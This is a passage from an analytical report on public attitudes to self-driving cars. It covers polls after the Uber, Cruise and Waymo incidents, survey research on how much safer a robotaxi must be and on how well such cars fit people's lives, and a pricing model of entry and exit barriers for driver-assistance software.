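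The first two rows come from AAA and the last from YouGov. Confidence clearly fell only after the Uber crash, and the pedestrian's death may not explain the whole ten-point rise in fear. Five days later, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, and AAA's next poll came after both crashes. Fear had also dropped by about 15 points during 2017, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal. Most of the rise remained nine months later. AAA then changed its method, so we can't tell from its figures whether the effect eventually faded.

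The Cruise crash was at least as alarming as Uber's. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and then pulled to the kerb with her trapped underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that both crashes reduced public confidence, but they cite no polls. AAA's polls do not show a fall in confidence after the Cruise crash. The 13-point rise in fear during the early 2020s came before it, and JD Power's confidence index was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2023. A brief national drop could have started and ended between AAA's yearly polls, and San Franciscans may have reacted more strongly than other Americans.

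The crash was still disastrous for Cruise. California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors, its owner, closed it in December 2024. Regulators and investors can act on their own, so a crash can end a robotaxi service even if national opinion changes little.

In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using Level 2 driver assistance hit a barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, China, and three students died. No published poll appears to have asked Chinese drivers the same question before and after the crash. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because within weeks the government told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving. In June, Xiaomi reported about 289,000 orders for its next car, the YU7, in the first hour of sales. Buyers had evidently not abandoned the brand,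 but they may have wanted the car for reasons other than its driver assistance and planned to leave that off.

In late 2025, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December. Many of the cars also froze at San Francisco intersections during a power cut that month. In January 2026, one hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In April, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymo's cars were still passing school buses in Austin and Atlanta. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that robotaxis set off protests by killing animals, and that a San Francisco politician called for letting residents vote on whether to allow the cars.

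National enthusiasm for driverless cars rose over this period despite the incidents. Waymo was also opening in new cities, and enthusiasm might have risen more without the incidents. But Americans' impression of Waymo itself worsened in 2026, so perhaps people blamed the company more than the technology.

National polls taken months apart are a poor way to measure the effect of a crash. It would be better to use a survey that was already under way when a crash happened, and compare people interviewed in the days before with those interviewed in the days after. Little else is likely to change much in so short a time. Asking the same question again a few months later would show whether the effect had faded.

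### The same risk from a person and a machine

Experiments can hold the risk constant, unlike real events. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a trip with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, chosen at random. They told both groups that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. They then repeated the experiment with 273 South Korean students. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

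| Rating | China, taxi driver | China, self-driving car | South Korea, taxi driver | South Korea, self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 |
| Willingness to ride | – | – | 6.12 | 4.64 |

The students trusted the car's driving less even though they had just read that it was as safe as a person's. They may not have believed the statement, or thought that an average could hide mistakes a human would never make.

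Lower trust accounted for about two thirds of the difference in how acceptable the Chinese students found the risk, and about two fifths of the difference among the South Koreans. For the South Koreans' willingness to ride, fear explained more of the difference than trust did. But the students gave all these ratings at the same time, so the study can't show that lower trust or fear came before their views on the risk and on riding.

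People also rate crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes involving ordinary cars, according to a 2019 study by Liu, Du and Xu that Liu and colleagues cite. This is the most direct evidence that a robotaxi crash can damage public opinion more than a human driver's crash of the same kind. But the participants were judging described crashes, and people may respond differently to news about a service they already use.

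### How much safer the car has to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured how much safety people demand, without asking them for a number. They showed 499 people in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. Half of the participants judged the risks of human driving, and half judged those of self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risk levels that the same share of each group would accept. By this measure, a self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe as a human driver.

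Liu and colleagues repeated the survey in South Korea. There, half the participants accepted a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 from human driving, but only about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. The table shows how many times as safe a self-driving car had to be in each country, averaged over different levels of acceptance.

| Type of harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
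| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In a follow-up check, the researchers told 120 South Korean students that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. The students' willingness to ride averaged 5.58 out of 10, not significantly different from the 6.04 for a human taxi driver in the earlier experiment. They still feared the self-driving taxi more, despite being told it was safer.

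These answers are better read as comparisons than as literal limits. The actual risk of dying on South Korea's roads was more than eight times what half of the participants said they would accept from human driving, yet South Koreans still travel by car. People are stricter in a survey than in daily life, probably because they don't have to give anything up when they answer.

The same problem affects a well-known American result. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. In their first survey, only 11% of 873 people said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer. But another 872 people, asked about a human Uber or Lyft driver, were no more willing to accept one who was 10% safer. Americans routinely take rides from drivers whose safety they know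 nothing about. The 11% is therefore weak evidence about attitudes to machines in particular. People preferred the human only when the driver or car was 75% or 90% safer than average.

A car that is four times as safe has 75% fewer crashes, and one that is five times as safe has 80% fewer. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, 81% or 82% by the two national comparisons, would meet the standard that people in China and South Korea set for injuries. If Americans set a similar standard, it can't be the main reason that most of them are uncomfortable with driverless cars. It seems more likely that they haven't heard about the safety record or don't believe it. The record also doesn't show whether the cars reduce deaths, which may matter because people set their highest standard for deaths.

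### Testing the explanations

**News coverage.** *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) names overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles to adoption. The news tells people about crashes but not how many miles the cars drove, which they need to know to put the crashes in context. Waymo estimates that by June 2026 its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, but the news can report only the roughly 183 that happened.

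As the fleet grows, people could hear about more crashes even if the cars get safer. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo has two or three injury crashes a week. If its mileage doubles while its crash rate falls by a quarter, it will have about four. A single failure would also shift people's beliefs more than a single success, as it does for a driver who counts trips. But national polls show no sign that the Cruise crash and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 made Americans warier, so coverage alone does not seem to determine opinion.

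People may compare robotaxis unfavourably with their own driving because riding in one means giving up control of the car. Loss of control can't explain the results of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, because a passenger has no control over a human taxi driver either. The students may have felt that they could at least speak to a human driver, or that a driver who shares the danger has a reason to be careful.

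**Blame.** Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame for imagined crashes in cars that a human and a computer controlled together. People blamed whichever one had made the mistake, and they blamed the human more when both had. *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States* (Stewart, 2026) found that most Americans mainly blamed the driver of a self-driving vehicle for a crash. If the manufacturer had said that nobody needed to supervise the car, most gave the manufacturer additional blame.

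These results apply best to Level 2 cars, because a robotaxi has no driver to take the blame. They suggest that a crash damages a company's reputation more when it contradicts the company's promises. They don't explain why people are reluctant to ride before anything has gone wrong.

In the first survey by Shariff and colleagues, the typical American thought 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly also wanted the car to be safer. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) concludes that a car safer than the average driver may not seem safe enough to most people.

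Some of this confidence is justified. If one driver in ten caused half of all crashes, the other nine would crash 44% less often than the average, so most drivers would be better than average. A sober, attentive driver is right to want a car that does more than beat an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. But for the typical driver's figure of 66% to be true, that one driver in ten would have to cause about 69% of all crashes. People can also easily be wrong about which group they belong to.

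The link with self-rated driving was also weaker in a second survey, which asked people to rank themselves against other drivers. In the first survey, people who thought they exceeded the 90% standard had about a quarter of other respondents' odds of accepting a car that met it. In the second, they had more than half the odds. Self-confidence is part of the explanation, but how much it matters depends on how researchers measure it. In an experiment, Shariff and colleagues also tried to correct people's views of their own driving, and concluded that such biases are very hard to overcome.

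### The case for caution

People have good reasons to question what robotaxi companies tell them. Cruise misled regulators about a serious injury, and every operator writes its own crash reports. Jang found that the wording of these reports can affect how a reader assigns responsibility. A language model was given the descriptions of 26 crashes in which vehicle damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other one. It identified this in only 7, even though it was instructed to use the point of contact. About 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off were described so incompletely that the model classified them as too minor to report to the police.

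The IIHS comparison is less affected by this problem because the researchers counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, however it was described. The mileage figures come from Waymo, but the company would have had to overstate them about threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. Deception on that scale is unlikely, though the public can't easily rule it out. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he lacked the information to say whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Carol Flannagan, another researcher at the university, says in a Waymo post that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons.

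A good record may also not last. A software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Koopman argues that a company should restart its safety count after a major update, since the earlier miles were driven with different software. That would discard too much evidence if most of the software is unchanged, although the old record still wouldn't guarantee that the updated version is safe. Waymo says it tests every major update on roads and in simulations.

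Experience in one city may not carry over to another, either. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 76% below it in Phoenix. In Austin the two rates were about the same, though Waymo had just two crashes there. Snow was rare in all the cities studied.

Waymo also relies on remote staff who help its cars in difficult situations. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should state how much help the cars receive. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed good industry practice, but this does not show how often the cars need it. The crash figures already include the benefit of that help, but passengers cannot be sure there will still be enough of it when the fleet is much larger or when many cars need it at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

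An individual loses very little by waiting to try a self-driving car. Based on the IIHS figures, a car with a human driver has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of being in an injury crash on a ten-mile trip, compared with about 1 in 360,000 for a Waymo. The difference is too small for anyone to notice over a few rides, so someone who already has a satisfactory way to travel can reasonably let others go first.

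The harm is much larger when millions of people wait. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that introducing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues object that the early cars would still cause many crashes, which could turn the public against them and delay the benefits. Public opinion after the Uber death supports that worry, but polls were steadier after the Cruise crash, which suggests that the public may now be more tolerant. Neither case shows what would happen if a robotaxi carrying a paying passenger caused several deaths.

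## What makes a self-driving system seem to fit someone's life, and can that change?

A better crash record gives people little reason to use a self-driving car if they think it doesn't suit them. That belief can depend on their driving habits, how much they enjoy driving, their wish for control, the trips they make, their values, or how closely the car's driving resembles their own. Some of these can change in a week, for instance when someone takes a job in another city, while others may last for decades.

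### How researchers measure compatibility

Motamedi, Wang and Chan (2018), in *User Acceptance and Public Policy Implications for Deployment of Automated Driving Systems*, concluded that three factors matter most to whether people accept full automation: safety, vehicle control and compatibility, and trust. They showed Californians a short video about Level 5 cars and asked them to rate statements from 1 to 7. One group considered a car of their own, and the other considered a shared car. For compatibility, both groups rated whether the car would drive as they would expect as a passenger. The first group also rated whether it would drive and choose routes as they do. The second also rated whether it would suit their preferred way of travelling and be as clean as their own car.

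Bay (2016), in *Innovation Adoption in Robotics*, instead asked 320 people in a Norwegian survey, 86% of them under 30, whether a self-driving car would fit their lifestyle, habits and way of doing things. A fast driver with a long commute might score low on the Californian statements, because the car would drive more cautiously than they do, and high on the Norwegian ones, because it would free up an hour a day.

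Some people don't want a car that drives like them, contrary to another assumption in the Californian statements. Motamedi and colleagues interviewed one Tesla owner who expected a fully automated car to be the better and safer driver, because the owner was so often distracted.

Researchers often measure other parts of compatibility under different names. *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (de Winter and Nordhoff, 2022) analyses the largest survey, in which 18,590 people in 17 countries answered questions about Level 3 cars. The survey's compatibility statement was about whether the car would work with a person's other digital devices. A statement about daily travel needs was much closer to what Rogers meant by compatibility, but it counted as "performance expectancy".

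| Part of compatibility | What people rated | What the researchers called it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits | Whether the car would fit their habits | Compatibility (Bay) |
| Driving style | Whether it would drive as they do | Compatibility (Motamedi and colleagues) |
| Typical trips | Whether it would meet their daily travel needs | Performance expectancy (de Winter and Nordhoff) |
| Wish for control | Whether they would feel safer if they could take over | Safety (Motamedi and colleagues) |
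| Values | Whether its lower emissions would oblige them to use it | Personal norm (Bay) |
| Self-image | Whether using it would reflect who they are | Self-identity (Bay) |
| Enjoyment of driving | How much they enjoy driving | Background question (Motamedi and colleagues) |

The answers about safety agreed with each other better after Motamedi and colleagues dropped the statement about taking over (the reliability score rose from 0.83 to 0.90). People's wish to be able to take over therefore seems partly separate from how safe they think the car is.

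Measures of enjoyment have a similar problem. Bay's respondents, like those in the 17-country survey, rated whether using the car would be enjoyable, which does not show whether they would miss driving. Many people might, since 44% of the Californian group that considered a car of their own enjoyed driving and only 10% did not.

### How closely compatibility is linked to intention

Most of these researchers report *standardised coefficients*. In Bay's model, the coefficient between compatibility and intention to use a self-driving car is 0.22. This means if two people match on everything else in the model, but one scores a standard deviation higher on compatibility, that person's intention will be 0.22 standard deviations higher on average. On Bay's seven-point scales, a person who scores 1.6 points higher on compatibility would score about 0.4 points higher on intention.

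Compatibility also had an indirect link, because people who thought the car would fit their lives tended to find it more useful, which was linked to greater willingness to use it. Adding this to the direct link brings compatibility's total to 0.35. Only general attitude to using the car had a larger total (0.44), while usefulness had 0.28 and enjoyment 0.23. Perceived risk, the closest thing in the model to doubts about reliability, had −0.15. Bay did not measure trust, so we can't tell from the survey whether compatibility would still matter as much once trust is accounted for.

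Motamedi and colleagues included trust but did not test a direct link between compatibility and intention. In their model, compatibility raises trust, trust makes the car seem safer, and a safer-seeming car seems more useful and more attractive to use. Multiplying the coefficients along the statistically significant routes gives the totals in the table.

| Survey | Sample | Compatibility and intention | Other direct links with intention |
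|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | 320 people in Norway | 0.22 directly, 0.35 in total | Attitude 0.44, usefulness 0.14, enjoyment 0.14 |
| Motamedi and colleagues, own car | 310 Californians | About 0.41, all indirect | Usefulness 0.97, safety 0.27 |
| Motamedi and colleagues, shared car | 250 Californians | About 0.54, all indirect | Usefulness 0.69, safety 0.29 |

The Californian totals are less informative than they look. The coefficient between compatibility and trust was 0.98 in both groups, so the two scores were almost identical. One reason is that someone who agrees that a car would "drive in the way that I would expect" will probably also agree that it would be "predictable and reliable", which was one of the trust statements. A model can't separate the effects of two scores that rise and fall together. For shared cars, the coefficient between compatibility and usefulness was 0.88 but not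 significant, although a link that strong would normally be easy to detect with 250 people.

Usefulness also had a much stronger direct link with intention than safety did, although Motamedi and colleagues did not include it among the three factors they called most critical.

Other researchers model compatibility differently. *Factors influencing autonomous vehicle adoption*, based on 274 responses, treats it as one of several qualities that make a car seem useful and easy to use. *Factors Influencing the Adoption of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* treats it as one of three beliefs that form a person's attitude, along with relative advantage and complexity. In both models, a car's other merits could make up for a poor fit.

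If compatibility is a prerequisite, as Li and colleagues assume, expected performance should affect willingness only among people who think the car suits them. *Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (2024) describes an earlier study in which compatibility strengthened the link between expected performance and intention. This supports a weaker version of the idea, because it does not show that the link disappears among people who think the car doesn't suit them.

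### What larger studies and reviews add

Saravanos (2026) reports in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* that people's intention to use a Level 3 car in the 17-country survey depended mainly on whether they expected it to be useful and enjoyable and thought other people would approve. Demographics and ease of use mattered less. The survey counted daily travel needs as part of usefulness, so fit with people's lives could matter a lot, but this result can't measure its effect separately.

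Reviews that pool earlier studies also emphasise usefulness and trust. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy combined 65 studies of 37,076 people and identified usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence as the critical factors. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, which combined 36 studies, found that trust contributed most, followed by usefulness and perceived risk. Its model did not include compatibility. A review can only pool factors that enough studies have measured, and many researchers start from the *technology acceptance model*, which predicts use from usefulness and ease of use alone. Compatibility's absence from these findings is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

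*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), the broadest review, combined 107 studies with 20 interviews. It confirmed that usefulness and trust are important, but also found that people were put off by a loss of autonomy and personal control. "Perceived behavioural control", a person's belief that they have the money, skill and opportunity to use the car, had only a weak effect. This is different from personal control, because someone can have the means to use a self-driving car and still hate letting the car drive.

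### Why a single survey can't show cause and effect

Nearly all these researchers measured beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire. Someone who likes the idea of self-driving cars may agree that the cars are useful, safe, enjoyable and suited to their life, and say they intend to use one, without having thought about each answer separately. The answers will then be strongly correlated even if none of the beliefs affects the intention. The intention could also affect the beliefs, because a person who has already decided to buy a self-driving car may persuade themselves that it fits their life.

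De Winter and Nordhoff tested for a general liking of this kind. A single underlying score explained 55% of the variation in people's answers to 41 questions about Level 3 cars, and no other pattern explained more than 4%. Some of this came from people who rushed and agreed with everything. But the score still explained 49% of the variation among people who took more than 20 minutes, compared with 60% among those who finished in under ten.

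De Winter and Nordhoff also showed that coefficients can be misleading when beliefs overlap this much. Older people tended to think that the cars would be harder to use, but in a model that predicted age from ease of use, trust and enjoyment together, the coefficient for ease of use changed sign, as if older people found the cars easier to use. Bay's measures overlapped less, so the 0.22 is more trustworthy than that coefficient, but it could still be quite different in a model that included different beliefs.

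In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) surveyed 1,250 Norwegians about shared self-driving vehicles. Trust, usefulness and comfort with other passengers were correlated, but a model that kept them separate fit the answers better than one that merged them, so a general liking for the vehicles probably doesn't fully explain the answers. Usefulness had the strongest link with intention to use the vehicles. The researchers did not measure compatibility separately because they considered it similar to usefulness.

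An attitude can also be linked to wanting a self-driving car because a third factor affects both. For *A Socio-Technical Model of Autonomous Vehicle Adoption*, Asmussen, Mondal and Bhat surveyed 1,021 people around Austin, Texas, in 2019, about half of them students. People who were comfortable with technology seemed more likely to want to be among the first buyers of a self-driving car, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for unmeasured traits that could affect both. Curiosity might be one such trait, since a curious person may both learn about technology and want to try the newest car. An unmeasured trait could also explain why people who think a self-driving car would fit their lives are more likely to want one.

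### Information, habits and changes in life

Short messages seem to do little to make a self-driving service look more suitable. Aasvik and colleagues randomly chose half of their respondents to read that a shared service was meant to be fast and affordable and to pick passengers up wherever they preferred. The others read that it could be used for daily trips and would stop for other passengers. The first group did not rate the service as significantly more useful. Texts about safety approval and comfort on board had no significant effect either. About 625 people read each version, which was probably enough to detect a shift of a sixth of a standard deviation, so any effect was likely to be small. But the service did not yet exist for most respondents, and a few sentences can't show people how it would work on their own commute.

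Habit may be one reason. Bay cites the psychologists Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood, who argued that in new situations, people form intentions that match what they have done before. A person who has driven to work for 20 years may keep driving even if they have no complaint about robotaxis. In the Austin survey, people from households with a car were less likely than others to choose a self-driving car, and especially unlikely to choose a shared one. This fits the habit explanation, but people may also own cars because they live where shared services would be inconvenient.

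If habit is the obstacle, a change of circumstances should weaken it. Moving house, starting a new job or having a child forces people to replan their trips, as a new workplace did for Ruth, the hypothetical Tesla owner. None of these surveys followed people through such a change, so they don't show how often it makes someone see a self-driving car as suitable.

Ageing can make a self-driving car more or less appealing. Someone who can no longer drive safely has much more to gain from a robotaxi, and many of the people in JD Power's survey who saw value in a driverless car said they would most want it in retirement. But in Austin, people aged 65 and over wanted more strongly than younger people to drive themselves and to control when and where they travelled. They were also less likely to choose a self-driving car than younger people with the same attitudes.

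De Winter and Nordhoff found a similar pattern for Level 3 cars. On the curve they fitted, acceptance peaked at about age 30, and at 69 it was 0.74 standard deviations below the overall average. The curve had the same general shape in each of the 17 countries. However, *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a review of 35 articles, found no significant link with age when it pooled their results. The studies also compare people of different ages at one time. Today's 69-year-olds may be wary because of their age or because they grew up with different cars. Only an effect of age would mean that today's 30-year-olds will become warier.

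Losing the ability to drive may affect compatibility more than age does. One of Bay's statements about usefulness was that a self-driving car would help people get around when they could not drive. Bay dropped it because the answers poorly matched those for the other usefulness statements. Being able to travel at all may be a different benefit from saving time, and a sample mostly of people in their twenties would have little reason to connect the two.

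But a service doesn't suit people just because they need it. In the Phoenix trial, the older and disabled riders mostly felt safe in Waymo's cars, but the limited service area made the cars less useful to them. A larger service area could improve compatibility for these riders more than a lower crash rate would.

### Two kinds of control

Asmussen and colleagues distinguish the wish to drive (driving control) from the wish to decide when, where and with whom one travels (mobility control). A privately owned driverless car offers mobility control but not driving control. A robotaxi also offers no driving control, and it offers less mobility control because passengers have to wait for it and stay inside its service area.

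The people in Austin ranked three options for their next vehicle purchase: an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a shared driverless service instead of a car. The ordinary car came first in 46% of the rankings, the self-driving car in 41% and the shared service in 13%. People with a strong wish to drive were less likely to choose the self-driving car. This tendency was stronger among women than men and weaker among people under 30.

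Women in the study were about 6 percentage points less likely than men to choose a self-driving car. The researchers estimated that safety concerns accounted for about half of this gap and the wish to drive for about a third. If these estimates are right, convincing women that the cars are safe would narrow the gap but not close it.

In an experiment within Bay's survey, a randomly chosen half of the respondents read about a self-driving car that a person could also drive, and the other half read about one with no manual controls. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the car would fit their lives or in how willing they were to use it. With 160 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point on the seven-point scale. The respondents, all young Norwegians, were also imagining a car that none of them could buy,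 and they might have cared more about manual controls if they had been shopping for a real one.

That result seems to conflict with the Heartbeat survey, in which three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over, whether or not they had ridden in a self-driving car. Part of the explanation may be that people want the option without expecting to use it. Of the 20 Tesla owners whom Motamedi and colleagues interviewed, 14 said they would never or rarely want to take control of a fully automated car. One of these 14 would do so only when they didn't trust it. Three other owners expected to take control occasionally, and one of them loved having the option to drive and "feel alive". A long record of reliable driving could make manual controls unnecessary for the first owner, who wants them as insurance, but not for the second, who wants them for the experience of driving.

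### What owners switch off

Owners can find one part of a Level 2 system suitable and another part useless. By early 2018, a group of 20 Tesla owners in the San Francisco Bay Area had used Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, for an average of about 20 months. Sixteen of them used it for more than 70% of their motorway driving. Of the two who seldom used it, one enjoyed driving too much to use it often and the other did not want to give up control.

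| Feature | Use among the 20 owners | Reasons for not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed control and lane keeping | All had used them | – |
| Automatic lane change | 3 did not use it | Too slow or too aggressive, and drivers felt that it would not stop once it had begun |
| Automatic parking | 17 had learned it but did not use it | Too slow, poor at finding spaces, parked too close to other cars |
| Summon, which moves the car with nobody inside | 1 used it often | No obvious purpose, or unwilling to let the car move unoccupied |

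Only some of these reasons concern reliability. A parking system that can't find a space is unreliable, and better software would fix it. A system that changes lanes more slowly than its owner would may be working as designed. Since some owners found it too slow and others too aggressive, no single setting would have suited them all. An adjustable driving style could help, within safe limits. Owners who saw no purpose in Summon probably wouldn't have used it even if it had worked perfectly.

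Longer use seems to have changed these owners' view of Autopilot's reliability more than their reasons for wanting it. They said convenience and lower stress appealed to them both before they bought the system and after they had used it. But nine recalled having no concerns beforehand, and after using it all but two could name a drawback, usually its limitations or unreliability. The owners were recalling their earlier views in a single interview, and people who had given up on the car would not have been interviewed.

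Interviews with twenty well-educated enthusiasts can't show how common each reason is, and Tesla's software has changed a great deal since 2018. The interviews are more useful for showing that an owner may switch off a feature even when it works. Over the long term, American drivers have moved towards preferring Level 2, which suggests that familiarity can make limited automation seem more suitable without making people want a driverless car.

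### Would a more reliable car persuade the people who refuse?

In Austin, 27% of respondents said they would never buy a self-driving car, close to the 30% in JD Power's 2026 survey who saw no value in one at any stage of life. Some of these people may say "never" because they doubt the car will ever be safe, and a good safety record could weaken that objection. Others may be unable to imagine needing one until they can no longer drive. Some drivers in the AAA Foundation's panel who first preferred little or no automation later chose Level 2 or higher, but that does not show that firm opponents of driverless cars change their minds.

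A better test would offer the same people several versions of a car at the same price. Suppose someone refuses a driverless car that is as safe as an average human driver. If they accept one that is ten times as safe, their objection was about reliability. If they accept it only when it also has a steering wheel, they want control. If they refuse every version, they have some other reason, perhaps their love of driving or the kind of trips they make. Repeating the test with the same people a few years later would show which of these objections last.

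Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that some people will keep refusing self-driving cars, but fewer than the 27% or 30% in the surveys. They probably include many people who drive for pleasure or whose sense of independence depends on driving. Even they may take a robotaxi, for example to get home from a bar. In Asmussen and colleagues' model, a strong wish to drive made people less likely to buy a self-driving car but did not directly reduce the appeal of a shared driverless service.

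## How do these beliefs make it harder to start or stop using a system?

People who change their minds about a self-driving system can't always act on their new beliefs. An *entry barrier* is anything that stops a person from starting to use a system. For example, a driver who bought a car without the necessary sensors may be unable to turn on the software two years later. An *exit barrier* is anything that makes it harder to stop. A driver who paid for a permanent licence, for instance, gets no money back by stopping. Both barriers matter most to car owners, because a robotaxi passenger has nothing to install or cancel.

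Li and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of how these barriers interact with beliefs about compatibility and reliability. In the model, a single carmaker decides how to sell the system and what to charge, knowing how customers will respond. They derived their results algebraically from the model's assumptions and did not check them against real purchases.

### What buyers believe before and after an upgrade

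The model has two stages, separated by a software upgrade. Everyone buys a car at the start. Half of the buyers are *progressive*, meaning they think the self-driving system is compatible with the way they use a car, and the other half are *conservative* and think it isn't. During the first stage, both groups learn more by using the system, talking to owners or following the news. By the second stage, a share α of each group finds the system compatible. If α is 0.6, 60% of progressives still think it's compatible, and 60% of conservatives now do too.

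Only people who find the system compatible consider its reliability. Each has a perceived reliability, θ (theta), which is between 0 and 1 and never changes. Li and colleagues spread buyers evenly over this range, so a tenth of them fall between 0.4 and 0.5 and another tenth between 0.8 and 0.9.

The system's quality is *q* in the first stage and rises to γ*q* with the upgrade. In each stage, a car is worth *v* to an owner who drives it. With the system on, it is worth *v*θ*q* before the upgrade and *v*θγ*q* after it. If *q* is 1.5, then before the upgrade, someone with complete confidence in the system (θ = 1) gets 1.5 times as much value from using it as from driving. Someone with a θ of 0.5 gets only 0.75 times as much and would rather drive.

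### Buying now, waiting or declining

Suppose every car comes with the hardware, and the maker sells a permanent software licence, which includes the upgrade, at price *p*. A progressive buyer can follow one of three plans. The table leaves out the price of the car, which everyone pays.

| Plan | Value over both stages |
|---|---|
| Buy now | *v*θ*q* + *v*θγ*q* − *p* |
| Wait for the upgrade, then buy | *v* + *v*θγ*q* − *p* |
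| Decline | 2*v* |

Setting two of these values equal gives the θ at which a buyer has no preference between the plans:

- Buying now beats waiting if θ is above 1/*q*.
- Waiting beats declining if θ is above (*v* + *p*)/(γ*qv*).
- Buying now beats declining if θ is above (2*v* + *p*)/((1 + γ)*qv*).

The price does not affect the choice between buying now and waiting, because the buyer pays it once in either case. People buy now if the current version is already better than driving themselves, and wait if it would be worse but the upgraded version would be worth its price.

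Nobody waits for the upgraded version if the licence costs *v*(γ − 1) or more, because anyone confident enough to pay that much for it would already gain from the current one.

Conservatives plan to do nothing. In the second stage, those who now find the system compatible face the same decision as a progressive who waited, so they buy if θ is above (*v* + *p*)/(γ*qv*).

### A worked example

In this example, *v* = 1, *q* = 1.5, γ = 1.3, α = 0.6, the licence price is 0.2, and every car has the hardware. If a stage of driving is worth $10,000 to people, the licence costs $2,000. This price is only an illustration, not the one that would earn the maker the most.

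The threshold for buying now is 1/1.5, or 0.667, and the threshold for waiting is 1.2/1.95, or 0.615. Of 1,000 progressives, 333 have a θ above 0.667 and buy at once. Another 51 fall between the thresholds and plan to wait, and the rest decline. After the upgrade, 31 of the 51 still find the system compatible and buy it.

Of 1,000 conservatives, 385 have a θ above 0.615. By the second stage, 60% of them find the system compatible, so 231 buy it. These 231 make up nearly 40% of all licence holders, although a first-stage survey would have recorded them all as uninterested.

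Of the 333 progressives who bought immediately, 133 find that the system doesn't suit them. They can stop using it but can't recover the $2,000. Someone who counted licences would classify them as adopters.

Optional hardware changes the outcome because buyers have to decide whether to get it when they buy the car. Conservatives decline it and, under the model's rules, can't add it later, so none of them can ever use the system. A subscription also changes the outcome, because people who wait avoid a payment and people who lose interest can stop paying. The table compares the three arrangements, with optional hardware priced at 0.1 and a subscription at 0.1 per stage. Each figure is rounded separately.

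| Per 1,000 progressives and 1,000 conservatives | Bundled hardware, licence | Optional hardware, licence | Bundled hardware, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives who start at once | 333 | 333 | 267 |
| Of these, later find it unsuitable | 133, with no refund | 133, with no refund | 107, who cancel |
| Progressives who plan to wait | 51 | 0 | 169 |
| Of these, later join | 31 | 0 | 102 |
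| Conservatives who join later | 231 | 0 | 262 |
| Licence holders or subscribers after the upgrade | 595 | 333 | 523 |

When the hardware is optional, the system loses 262 customers, 231 of them conservatives who changed their minds too late. Of the people who subscribe immediately, 40% leave, but more than three times as many progressives plan to wait with a subscription as with a licence.

The number who wait depends heavily on the price. In this example, the maker would earn the most by charging about 0.60 for a licence. At that price, 247 progressives would buy at once, nobody would wait, and 109 conservatives would buy later.

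### Entry and exit barriers in four sales strategies

A maker can bundle the hardware with every car or make it optional, and can license the software permanently or rent it by subscription. This gives four strategies.

| Hardware | Software | Entry barrier | Exit barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Licence | High, because buyers have to choose the hardware with the car | High, because neither payment is refundable |
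| Optional | Subscription | High, for the same reason | Low for the software, but the hardware money is gone |
| Bundled | Licence | Low, because any owner can buy the software later | High once the owner has paid |
| Bundled | Subscription | Low | Low |

If self-driving hardware is optional, a buyer who doubts the system and declines the hardware can't use the system for as long as they keep the car, so mistaken doubts last longer than they otherwise would. Someone who buys a licence out of mistaken enthusiasm loses money but can still drive the car themselves.

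Tesla's Cybercab doesn't fit neatly into the table. It has no steering wheel, so an owner who tires of being driven can only give up the car, even though its compulsory subscription looks like a low exit barrier.

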